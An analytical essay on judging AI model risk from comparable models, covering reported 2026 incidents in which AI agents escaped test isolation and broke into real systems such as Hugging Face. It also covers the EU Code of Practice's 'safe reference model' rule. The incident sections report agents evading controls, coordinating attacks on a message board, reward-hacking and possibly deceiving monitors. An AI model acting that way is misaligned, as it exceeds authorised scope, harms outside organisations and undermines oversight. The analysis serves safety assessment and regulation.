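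The harm done by the worst-class rule depends on the action it triggers. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% and each failure is a loss of 20, so that leaving a model alone has an expected loss of 0.4. With ten classes of five cases each, there is still about a 64% chance of at least one failure, and the rule will then call for a retest that wastes 0.6 on average. That waste is tolerable, but it could be very large if the rule called for withdrawing a useful model instead.

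### Choosing a class for its answer

People can disagree in good faith about the right class. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by an experienced forecaster, argues that the choice always depends on how a person thinks the world works. To predict how long Kim Jong Un will live, we could compare him with North Korean men of his age, with his father and grandfather, who lived to 70 and 82, or with other dictators of small countries. If we narrow the class to dictators of small nuclear powers who remember what happened to Gaddafi, Kim is its only member. The essay recommends consulting several models of the situation instead of looking for the one correct class.

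That is good advice for a forecaster whose only aim is to be right, but a developer who wants to keep selling a model can also consult several classes and then report the most flattering one. If there are ten separate classes of five models each, and the true failure rate is 10%, the chance that at least one class has no failures is over 99.9%. At a true rate of 30%, it is still 84%. A critic who wants the model withdrawn can search the same ten classes for a bad one, and at a true rate of 10% has a 57% chance of finding one where at least two of the five models failed. Real classes overlap, which makes these extremes somewhat less likely, but there are also far more than ten ways to group models.

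People who disagree about reference classes can also disagree about whose losses to count. Suppose that when a model fails, its developer loses 4 in business and repairs, but the total loss is 20 when harm to other people is included. Even if both accept the tier's failure rate of 20%, the developer is better off leaving the model alone, while a regulator who counts all the harm wants a retest. If the developer nevertheless argues for using the clean record of the target's base, persuading it to accept a different reference class will not resolve the conflict.

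One remedy is for the developer and the regulator to name the class before anyone counts failures. They would write down which features define the class, who decides about borderline members, which behaviour counts as a failure, and what chance of failure would lead to a retest. If they use several classes, they would also agree on how to combine them. Anyone could still point to another class later, but readers would know that somebody had picked it after seeing the results.

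Naming the class in advance helps less if the person naming it already knows the results. A developer who has watched four models built on the same base behave well for a year can choose that base as the class and be sure of a clean record. It is therefore better if someone without a stake in the answer chooses the class, or if the class includes only models tested after it was agreed.

Another limitation of naming classes in advance is that people can't list a class whose importance they haven't recognised. In the summer of 2026, models tested by the same contractor turned out to be an important class, one that few people would have listed beforehand. A rule that forbade new classes would have excluded it. A better rule would allow new classes but exclude the cases that suggested a class from the evidence for it.

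### The intrusions of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four leading developers confirmed that their models had entered the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was the first, disclosing its involvement on 21 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents in an internal evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

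That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and all took place in tests supplied by Irregular, a contractor that evaluates AI models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

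OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar experiences with the same contractor, Irregular. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had entered a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Meta disclosed its case the next day, and a spokesperson attributed it to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (The Irish Times, 2026).

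The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models internet access on purpose, to make its tests realistic, and found 19 events in which they went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests.

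| Who ran the tests | Models involved | Internet access | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocked, but agents got round the controls | July | July |
| Irregular, for Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Open by mistake | From April | 30 July |
| Irregular, for OpenAI | Not named | Open by mistake | Not stated | 4 August |
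| Irregular, for Meta | Muse Spark | Open by mistake | Not stated | 5 August |
| Irregular, for Google | Gemini | Open by mistake | May | 18 September |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 | Open on purpose | July | 4 August |

Press reports sometimes merged these cases. The Irish Times counts the Hugging Face breach among the cases involving Irregular, but OpenAI describes the breach as separate. The distinction matters here because OpenAI's agents overcame a barrier, while the models in Irregular's tests went through a connection that nobody knew was open.

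### What another developer could infer

Another developer might read this news on 6 August 2026, when its own model has been in service for some months. Nobody has altered that model, so its tendencies are the same as they were in June. But the developer now knows more about how such models behave and in which situations, so it should revise its estimate. Leaving the model unchanged is therefore no reason to skip a reassessment, and in some cases the EU's Code of Practice sets a deadline for one.

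The developer might start with its own models, none of which has been involved in a known intrusion. That record is weak evidence if nobody has searched the logs. Until 23 July, Anthropic could have claimed the same record for its models, although the first intrusions dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either, so a lack of complaints doesn't show much.

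Google's case confirms that a developer's silence was unreliable evidence that it had had no incident. Irregular told Google about the intrusions at the end of July, but Google saw no need to announce them because the model had done no damage. Someone comparing developers on 6 August would have put Google among those without an incident. As late as September, Google was "one of the only AI labs" that had disclosed none, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

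A class of equally capable models looks more relevant. OpenAI warns that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, those models could do similar damage, but capability alone doesn't show that they would try. To investigate whether such a model would, Anthropic trained one similar in capability to its Opus line on 80 sets of tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

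This experiment suggests that training on tasks that reward cheating matters more than capability. OpenAI's findings also suggest this, since elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Neither result is conclusive. Anthropic ran its experiment entirely in simulation and chose the 80 sets of tasks because they were known to be faulty. But the developer in our story can check whether its own training rewarded cheating. When Anthropic checked its training environments, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems of various kinds, so a developer that has never checked should not assume that its own have none.

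The third class consists of models tested under the same arrangement. By 6 August, three of Irregular's customers had reported intrusions. Irregular had not said how many customers were unaffected, so nobody outside the firm could calculate a rate. If our developer is also a customer, it can still decide whether to search its logs. Suppose that missing an intrusion would be 20 times as bad as having to do a search. A search is then worthwhile if the rate is above 5%. With three affected customers, it is above 5% unless at least 57 were unaffected, which seems unlikely for a small specialist firm. If missing an intrusion were only four times as bad, the threshold would be 25%. Nine unaffected customers would be enough to bring the rate down to that, so the decision could easily depend on the number Irregular had not disclosed.

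The testing arrangement was the best of the three classes for this purpose. It would have led Google to search its logs if Irregular hadn't already told it what had happened. But "customers of Irregular" may be too narrow, because models also went out of bounds in AISI's tests, which had nothing to do with Irregular. In both Anthropic's and AISI's accounts, the models had a task that required breaking into simulated systems, ran without some of their usual safeguards, and had no clear instructions about how to use the internet. A developer whose tests share those features should be concerned even if it has never dealt with Irregular.

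None of this gives a rate for ordinary service. Most customers don't ask a model to break into anything, and Anthropic states that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened in the tests. That is Anthropic's judgement about safeguards that were switched off at the time. Customers who have the model without those safeguards, as some of Anthropic's partners do, are much closer to the test conditions. The developer in our story should therefore assess customers with and without the safeguards separately, and might reasonably retest the model only for those without them.

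The best class also depends on which behaviour we want to predict. Models from four developers entered real systems after being told that everything around them was simulated, so the developer seems to matter little for predicting that. Models differ more in what they do after finding evidence that the target is real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that the system was not real. Anthropic's internal model stopped, and Google says Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases.

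ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini with "Anthropic's Claude model", which did not stop. This treats three Claude models, which each responded differently, as one. Anthropic observes that its newest model behaved best and hopes that more advanced models will respond more appropriately, but warns that these were not controlled comparisons. If exactly one of three models stops, and age makes no difference, there is a one-in-three chance that it is the newest. The models also faced different scenarios, which could explain the difference just as well.

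### How many cases are there?

In August Irregular published its own account. It gave no total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular argued that the public cases had "the same underlying issue" and were not materially separate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause can still be separate incidents.

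Both positions are partly right, because the number of cases depends on what we want to estimate. Irregular's error is close to a single case if we want to know how often testing contractors leave a connection open by mistake, however many models used that connection. If we want to know how often models enter real systems when they can, we have at least six models from four developers. But those six are not fully independent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a test in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and they may be describing the same test.

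The same question arises on a larger scale with the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent was a running copy of a model with its own task. If we mistook each agent for a separate model, we would conclude that 58% of models join such attacks, with an interval of only 56% to 61%.

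Nearly all these agents ran one of two models. METR's main set of transcripts contains 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model share all their weights, so the effective sample size is about two for inferences about another developer's model. The transcripts are still useful for studying how those two models behave across situations.

Even as a sample of situations, the 1,200 agents amount to fewer than 1,200 independent cases, because they influenced one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single agent. Once a few agents had decided to attack Hugging Face, the other agents' decisions were no longer independent of theirs.

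The 58% also depends on which agents we count. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's figures cover only those that used the message board. The 700 are less than 4% of all the agents launched. That figure could also mislead, because most of the others may never have come across the board and so never had the choice.

The tasks made a large difference too. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. METR found that the agents who looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. For another developer, "models given impossible tasks and a great deal of time" may be a more useful class than "models as capable as OpenAI's".

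In its investigation, METR did not try to establish whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. Another developer most needs those facts to decide which reference class its own model belongs in. METR has called for deeper investigations after such incidents, and The Decoder lists some of the questions they would answer: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Other developers could use each answer to check whether their models share a relevant feature with the ones that failed.

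### Searching after an incident

A plot of these incidents by disclosure date would show none before July 2026 and then a sudden wave, although the wave actually began in April at the latest. Much of the apparent surge came from people searching for past incidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search, Anthropic urged other developers to do the same, and Irregular contacted its customers.

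A search also finds more of the behaviours it is designed to catch. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI improved its automated monitors to catch more of the behaviours involved, and then went through its training records again. That is a sensible way to learn how the behaviour developed, but the resulting counts can mislead when developers are compared. Suppose that two developers each have ten such episodes in their logs. If one developer's monitors catch 90% of them and the other's catch 20%, the first will report nine and the second two. The more careful developer will appear to have the more dangerous model, which gives developers a reason not to improve their monitors.

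The way investigators select transcripts can determine the result. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nearly every agent in such a set will have some connection to the intrusion, whatever the proportion among agents in general. OpenAI later supplied the larger set, made up of transcripts from agents that used the message board. METR considers that set close to complete for the board's users, but it is still a poor basis for estimating how many agents would behave well if they never found the board.

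The transcripts were so long that METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught its agents making several errors, thought their summaries might be too charitable to the agents they described, and could not rule out deliberate deception.

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it was large enough. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that searched 1,000 runs would find nothing 96% of the time, and it would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number needed could be higher or lower, because four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same scenario. A developer that never ran a similar scenario might find nothing in a million runs. Anthropic also added to its first count, disclosing a fourth incident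 in September, according to ETV Bharat.

The same caution applies to our four clean models. If the true rate on the target's base were 20%, and checkers noticed only half of the models that overstepped, all four would appear clean 66% of the time instead of 41%. Anyone who cites a class in a safety argument should state how many of its members were searched, how they were searched, and whether this was before or after an incident. Models that nobody has searched should be left out of the count, because counting them as clean lowers the rate without adding evidence.

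## Rules that judge a model by a comparable one

A regulator can reduce disputes about reference classes by writing the comparison into a rule before anyone needs it. The European Union has such a rule. Its AI Act gives extra duties to the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, meaning the firms that put them on the market. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help providers comply with the Act. The Code came out on 10 July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

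The rule is in an appendix to that chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, allows a provider to skip some duties for a model that compares well with a "safe reference model". The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for one risk and not for another. Under the chapter, every provider has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The behaviour in our example, acting outside authorised scope, would matter mainly for loss of control.

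### The reference model

A model can become a safe reference model in two ways. Either the provider has put it through the chapter's full assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office, or the model was on the market before 10 July 2025. In both cases the provider also needs "sufficient visibility" into how the model is built and how it behaves, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

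The exception for older models covers some powerful systems. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters name OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of the time. Any of these could serve as a reference without an assessment under the Code. Their long record of use can partly replace that assessment, but only to the extent that somebody has searched it for problems.

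The visibility condition is easier to meet for a provider's own models. Under the chapter, a provider is presumed to have sufficient visibility into every model it developed itself. For another firm's model, the presumption applies only if the provider has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Published weights meet part of this requirement, but the developer may have kept the training data and internal test results private.

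This preference is reasonable because a provider can hardly vouch that two models are alike if it knows little about one of them. But it makes the developer part of the reference class for every risk, even though the developer is a better predictor of some risks than others. In the studies discussed earlier, a model's developer predicted fairly well whether it would avoid blackmail, but barely predicted how often it sent misleading emails in a simulated market. The preference also helps established firms, because a new provider has no earlier models of its own to use for comparison.

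### The comparison

To treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer", the provider has to meet four requirements.

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about |
| Benchmarks | On relevant, light-weight tests, the new model never scores higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error |
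| Known differences | The provider knows of no difference that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher |
| Safety margin | The provider allows for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model |

The relevant differences include architecture, capabilities, safety measures, propensities (what a model tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). The provider may ignore a minor gain in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.

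Two widely accessible web copies of the chapter, one from the Future of Life Institute and one from Alexander Zacherl, a drafter, word these requirements differently from the official PDF. In both copies, the tests must cover general capabilities as well as those specific to the risk, and the list of differences omits architecture and affordances. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, tells readers to rely on the PDF where the texts differ.

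The web wording seems better on the choice of tests. The official text requires only "relevant" benchmarks, and two models can match on one test but not on another, as Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 32B did. A provider that compared two models only on general knowledge could easily miss that one was much better at breaking into computers.

The benchmark requirement is also hard to apply because scores are noisy. Suppose two models are equally good and would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the difference between their scores will have a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. If the provider runs ten such benchmarks and allows no margin, the new model will score no higher than the other model on every one of them only about one time in a thousand.

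With a margin of two standard errors, or 5.8 points, an equally good model would pass all ten benchmarks about 79% of the time. But 5.8 points is rather large for a "negligible" margin, and some models that ought to fail would pass. A new model that was truly 5.8 points better at the skill that matters most for the risk, and equal on the other nine benchmarks, would still pass about 41% of the time.

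The safety margin works in the opposite direction. To be 95% confident that the new model is no better on a single benchmark, the provider would want it to score at least 4.8 points below the reference. An equally good model would do that only one time in twenty. A strict provider would therefore use the rule only for models clearly weaker than the reference, while a lenient one could also use it for slightly stronger models. Using longer benchmarks or giving both models the same questions would narrow the gap between these two readings. The chapter does not specify either margin.

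Signatories could agree on one through their Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to keep the application of the Code coherent. To help developers draft their own safety frameworks, METR (2025) also provides an example with a section headed "Similarly safe or safer models". But the example doesn't necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework, and it can't show how any developer has applied the rule.

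### What the status saves a provider

A provider whose model qualifies can skip several duties:

- It need not have independent outside evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment.
- It need not give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. For other models, this access includes the version with the fewest safety measures and, where available, the model's written reasoning.
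- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model. If all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework either.
- It need not update that report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models. This exemption applies only if the model qualifies for every risk that the provider has identified.

The provider still has to test the model itself, report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a report justifying the choice of reference model and the claim that the two models are similar.

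The case for these exemptions is that outside evaluators are scarce. The drafters assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. But the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass this threshold within a few years. Many will be well behind the frontier, and examining each one as closely as the first model of its strength would waste evaluators' time.

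The drawback is that the status mainly exempts the provider from scrutiny by outsiders. It requires that there be no *known* difference that raises the risk, and outside evaluators are among the people most likely to find one. A provider that has looked less hard will know of fewer differences and qualify more easily. The AI Office can correct for this to some extent, because it receives the justification and can ask for more samples of the test results, but it would be judging evidence collected by the provider rather than by someone else.

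### Similar models and warnings

The chapter also has a looser category, the "similar model". The provider assumes, based on whatever information it has, that such a model has materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. The model can come from any firm, and it need not have been assessed or have a clean record. Safe reference models also count as similar models.

Providers have to consider similar models mainly when looking for risks. They use information about these models to list possible risks. When testing their own model, they have to match the tools and software that customers use with similar models, unless they can rule out that their own model will be used that way. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can also be a reason for providers to reassess their own model or their whole safety framework.

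Neither the measure on general background information nor the one on monitoring after release uses the term. The first does suggest that providers study incident databases and the capabilities of rival models. The second refers only to the stricter "similarly safe or safer" status, as grounds for withholding free access from outside evaluators.

As a result, bad news about another firm's model affects a provider much more readily than good news. This makes sense when an unnecessary reassessment does far less harm than a missed danger. It is also less crude than always judging a model by the worst class, because an incident prompts a new assessment without determining its result.

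A provider need not send the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. But it must still update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, and the rules give an incident involving a similar model as one example. A developer that read about the intrusions in August 2026 could therefore have had to reassess a model that had not changed since June. The only deadline is "a reasonable amount of time".

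The developer would first have to decide whether its model was similar to those involved. It could compare published test scores, but it would know little about the propensities of a rival's model, so it could often claim in good faith that the two were not similar. The class that proved so useful that summer, models tested by the same contractor, does not depend on similarity between models. It fits better under another ground for reassessment, that new developments have cast serious doubt on whether earlier tests predict behaviour outside the test environment.

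### Which class does the rule select?

In practice, the rule selects a single model, usually one of the provider's own, that is at least as capable as the target and has no known problem. In our example, the four models built on the target's base model are natural candidates. Suppose the target's developer made all four, but only two score as high as the target. The other two don't qualify, even though they are just as closely related to it.

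The provider needs only one reference model, but how far one clean model should lower our estimate for the target depends on how alike the two are. Before we look at any relatives, that estimate is the tier's rate of 20%. If we give that rate the weight of ten models, as we did earlier, one clean relative lowers the estimate only to 18%. If the two models are as alike as the small models that Chang and colleagues built on one base and put through the same post-training, the estimate falls to about 4%. The rule is therefore reasonable for near-copies but weak for looser relatives, and the requirement of no known differences has to separate the two.

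That requirement could miss an important difference. If a provider repeats pretraining with the same data and procedure but a new seed, it may know of no difference between the new model and the old one except the run itself. Yet among those small models, two from the same run had much more similar weak points than two from different runs of the same recipe. The chapter's examples of relevant differences do not include the pretraining run or the training data, although the provider's report must describe how the training method and data differ from those of its other models. The rule would be better if it explicitly required providers to compare pretraining runs and training data.

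The records of other classes matter only through the requirement to explain differences between the target and the reference model. Six of the twenty models that share the target's training method overstepped. If the reference model was trained by a different method, the provider would have to explain why the target's method, despite its poor record, did not matter. If both models were trained by the same method, there is no difference to report, and the poor record could count only as a reason to doubt the reference model itself.

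The benchmark requirement assumes that a weaker model is no more dangerous than a stronger one. This is usually right for help with building weapons, because a model can't give advice it doesn't have. The assumption is much less convincing for loss of control, since capability is a poor guide to how models behave. Many qualifying models will probably be smaller, cheaper versions of a provider's flagship. A smaller version may be worse at keeping track of its instructions, or may have had less safety training, and either could make it overstep more often.

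But the requirement does stop a provider from using a predecessor's clean record to avoid outside evaluation if the successor scores higher by more than a minor amount. A more capable model may behave worse than its predecessor, as in OpenAI's GPT line, where the newer version broke rules far more often than the older one.

### When the reference model fails

A reference model can lose its status, for example after an incident. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped for the model that depended on the old one. If a reference model had lost its status on 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed its three incidents, the provider would have had until the end of January 2027.

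Six months is a long time by the chapter's own standards, since a provider has to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The provider may have to act before the six months are up, because the reference model counts as a similar model, and an incident involving a similar model can require an earlier reassessment. If the provider concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, it also has to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the dependent model. But these duties depend on the provider's judgement, unlike the fixed six-month limit, so a shorter limit for the missing outside tests would be safer.

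It is also too easy for a provider to replace a reference model that fails. Suppose the reference model is one of four models on the target's base, and it is found to have overstepped. The provider replaces it with one of the other three, and the target keeps its status. But the base's record has gone from 0 of 4 models overstepping to 1 of 4, which raises our estimate for the target from 14% to 21% if we weight the tier's rate as ten models. A conscientious provider would see the failure as a reason to doubt the replacement too. Explicitly requiring providers to explain why the replacement is not affected would ensure that others did the same.

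US regulation of medical devices shows what can happen without such a limit. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of question about safety and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

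A manufacturer's voluntary recall of the predicate does not in itself cancel the clearance of devices that relied on it or prevent later devices from using it. In 2023 Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that devices cleared on the basis of predicates with the most serious kind of recall were much more likely to have such a recall themselves, as we would expect if devices inherit flaws from their predicates. The EU's rule is better in this respect because a model that depends on a failed reference eventually loses its exemptions unless it has a new basis for them.

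A predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, so small differences can accumulate over a long chain. The same could happen with models. If each new model scored two points higher than its reference, and each provider dismissed the gain as minor, the eighth new model would score 16 points above the original. The EU's chapter seems to prevent this, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside evaluation has arguably not done so. But the text doesn't say this outright, and it would be easy to add that no model may serve as a reference if its own status depends on comparison with another.

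### Arguments by analogy

The EU's rule turns an argument by analogy into a procedure. The argument assumes that the reference model's risk is acceptable and that the new model is no worse in any way that affects the risk. If we are 95% sure of each assumption and the two are independent, we can be only about 90% sure that both hold.

Lee and colleagues list comparative arguments as one of five types of argument in safety cases for AI, and analogy as one of the forms of reasoning that connect evidence to a claim. They point out that the systems used for comparison, whether people or older software, were often never formally certified, so a successful comparison shows only that the new system is no worse than the old one. Comparison with a reference model that qualified only because it was on the market before July 2025 has the same limit. If the reference model was too risky, a new model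 that matches it perfectly is too risky as well.

Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 is also an analogy, but with a looser condition. The EU's rule requires the comparison model to be at least as capable as the new one, while Anthropic requires only that the predecessor not be dramatically less capable. The looser condition suits Anthropic's question of whether the model has hidden harmful goals, since even a somewhat weaker predecessor would probably have shown signs of them. It would not suit a claim about dangerous skills, because a more capable successor may have skills that its predecessor lacked.

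Some specialists in safety engineering would object to putting any such argument into a fixed rule. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases are valuable because people can fit them to a particular context and revise them throughout a system's life. They also criticise arguments that a system is safe because its developer tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. They note that confidence in aerospace comes from careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one part of this.

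On this view, benchmark scores leave out much of what matters, so a provider should also compare how it made the two models, for instance whether it filtered the same material from the training data and checked that neither model had been rewarded for cheating. That seems right, and the requirement on known differences allows it. But the advantage of a fixed rule over a flexible argument is that an outsider can check whether the provider has followed it. Without a fixed rule, the provider could choose both the reference model and the standard of similarity.

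### What an old version's record can prove

Engineers who certify critical software often have to judge a new version from the record of an old one. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed a method for this called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete set of prior probabilities, such as the beta distributions we used for bases. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, then calculates with the least favourable prior probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

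The following example, with invented numbers, applies this idea to two versions of a model. The rates are shares of tasks in which one version oversteps, not shares of models in a class. We want to be confident that the rate is no higher than *p* = 1 in 1,000. Suppose that the assessor's only belief about the old version is that there is a probability *θ* that it never oversteps. If it does sometimes overstep, its rate could be anything above zero. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is just above *p*, which is too high but is otherwise the easiest to reconcile with a clean record. After *n* independent tasks without overstepping, the assessor can be sure to at least the following degree that the old version's rate is no higher than *p*:

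*θ* / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

To say anything about the new version, the assessor needs another belief, the probability *φ* that it is no worse than the old one. We assume for now that *φ* doesn't depend on how good the old version was. The assessor has assumed nothing about how much worse a worse version would be, so in the least favourable case its rate is too high. The confidence in the new version is therefore *φ* times the confidence in the old one. The table uses *θ* = 50% and *φ* = 90%.

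| Clean tasks by the old version | Confidence in the old version | Confidence in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 66% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 86% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The first 3,000 tasks in the old version's record nearly double our confidence in the new version, but that confidence never exceeds 90%, however long the record. We would learn more about the old version from another million clean tasks, but they wouldn't make the new one any more likely to be as good.

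The limit can be lower still, because the two beliefs may be connected. If the old version never oversteps, the new one can't improve on it, and any overstepping makes the new one worse. In the least favourable case, the new version is worse only when the old one is perfect. The 10% chance that it is worse then lies entirely within the 50% chance that the old version is perfect, so a long clean record for the old version leaves us only 80% confident in the new one.

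The value of *φ* therefore matters more than the length of the record. The EU's rule supports that value only indirectly, because a provider can know of no harmful difference between two models without being 90% sure that there is none. A provider could estimate *φ* from its own history by counting how often models that seemed no worse than their predecessors turned out to be worse. If 2 of 20 did, 90% would be a reasonable estimate, though the 95% interval would be about 68% to 99%.

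Tests of the new version can raise the limit. Suppose that the old version has completed 10,000 clean tasks, that the two beliefs are independent, and that the new version then completes 1,000 clean tasks. Our confidence in the new version rises from 90% to about 96%. Someone who ignored the old version, and began with a 50% chance that the new one never oversteps, would need about 3,200 clean tasks to reach the same level. The old record therefore reduces the testing needed by about two-thirds, provided that the tasks resemble those the new version will be given in use and that the checkers notice when it oversteps. An evaluator who does not depend on the provider is better placed to check both conditions, but the EU's rule exempts a comparable model from independent outside evaluation, among other duties.
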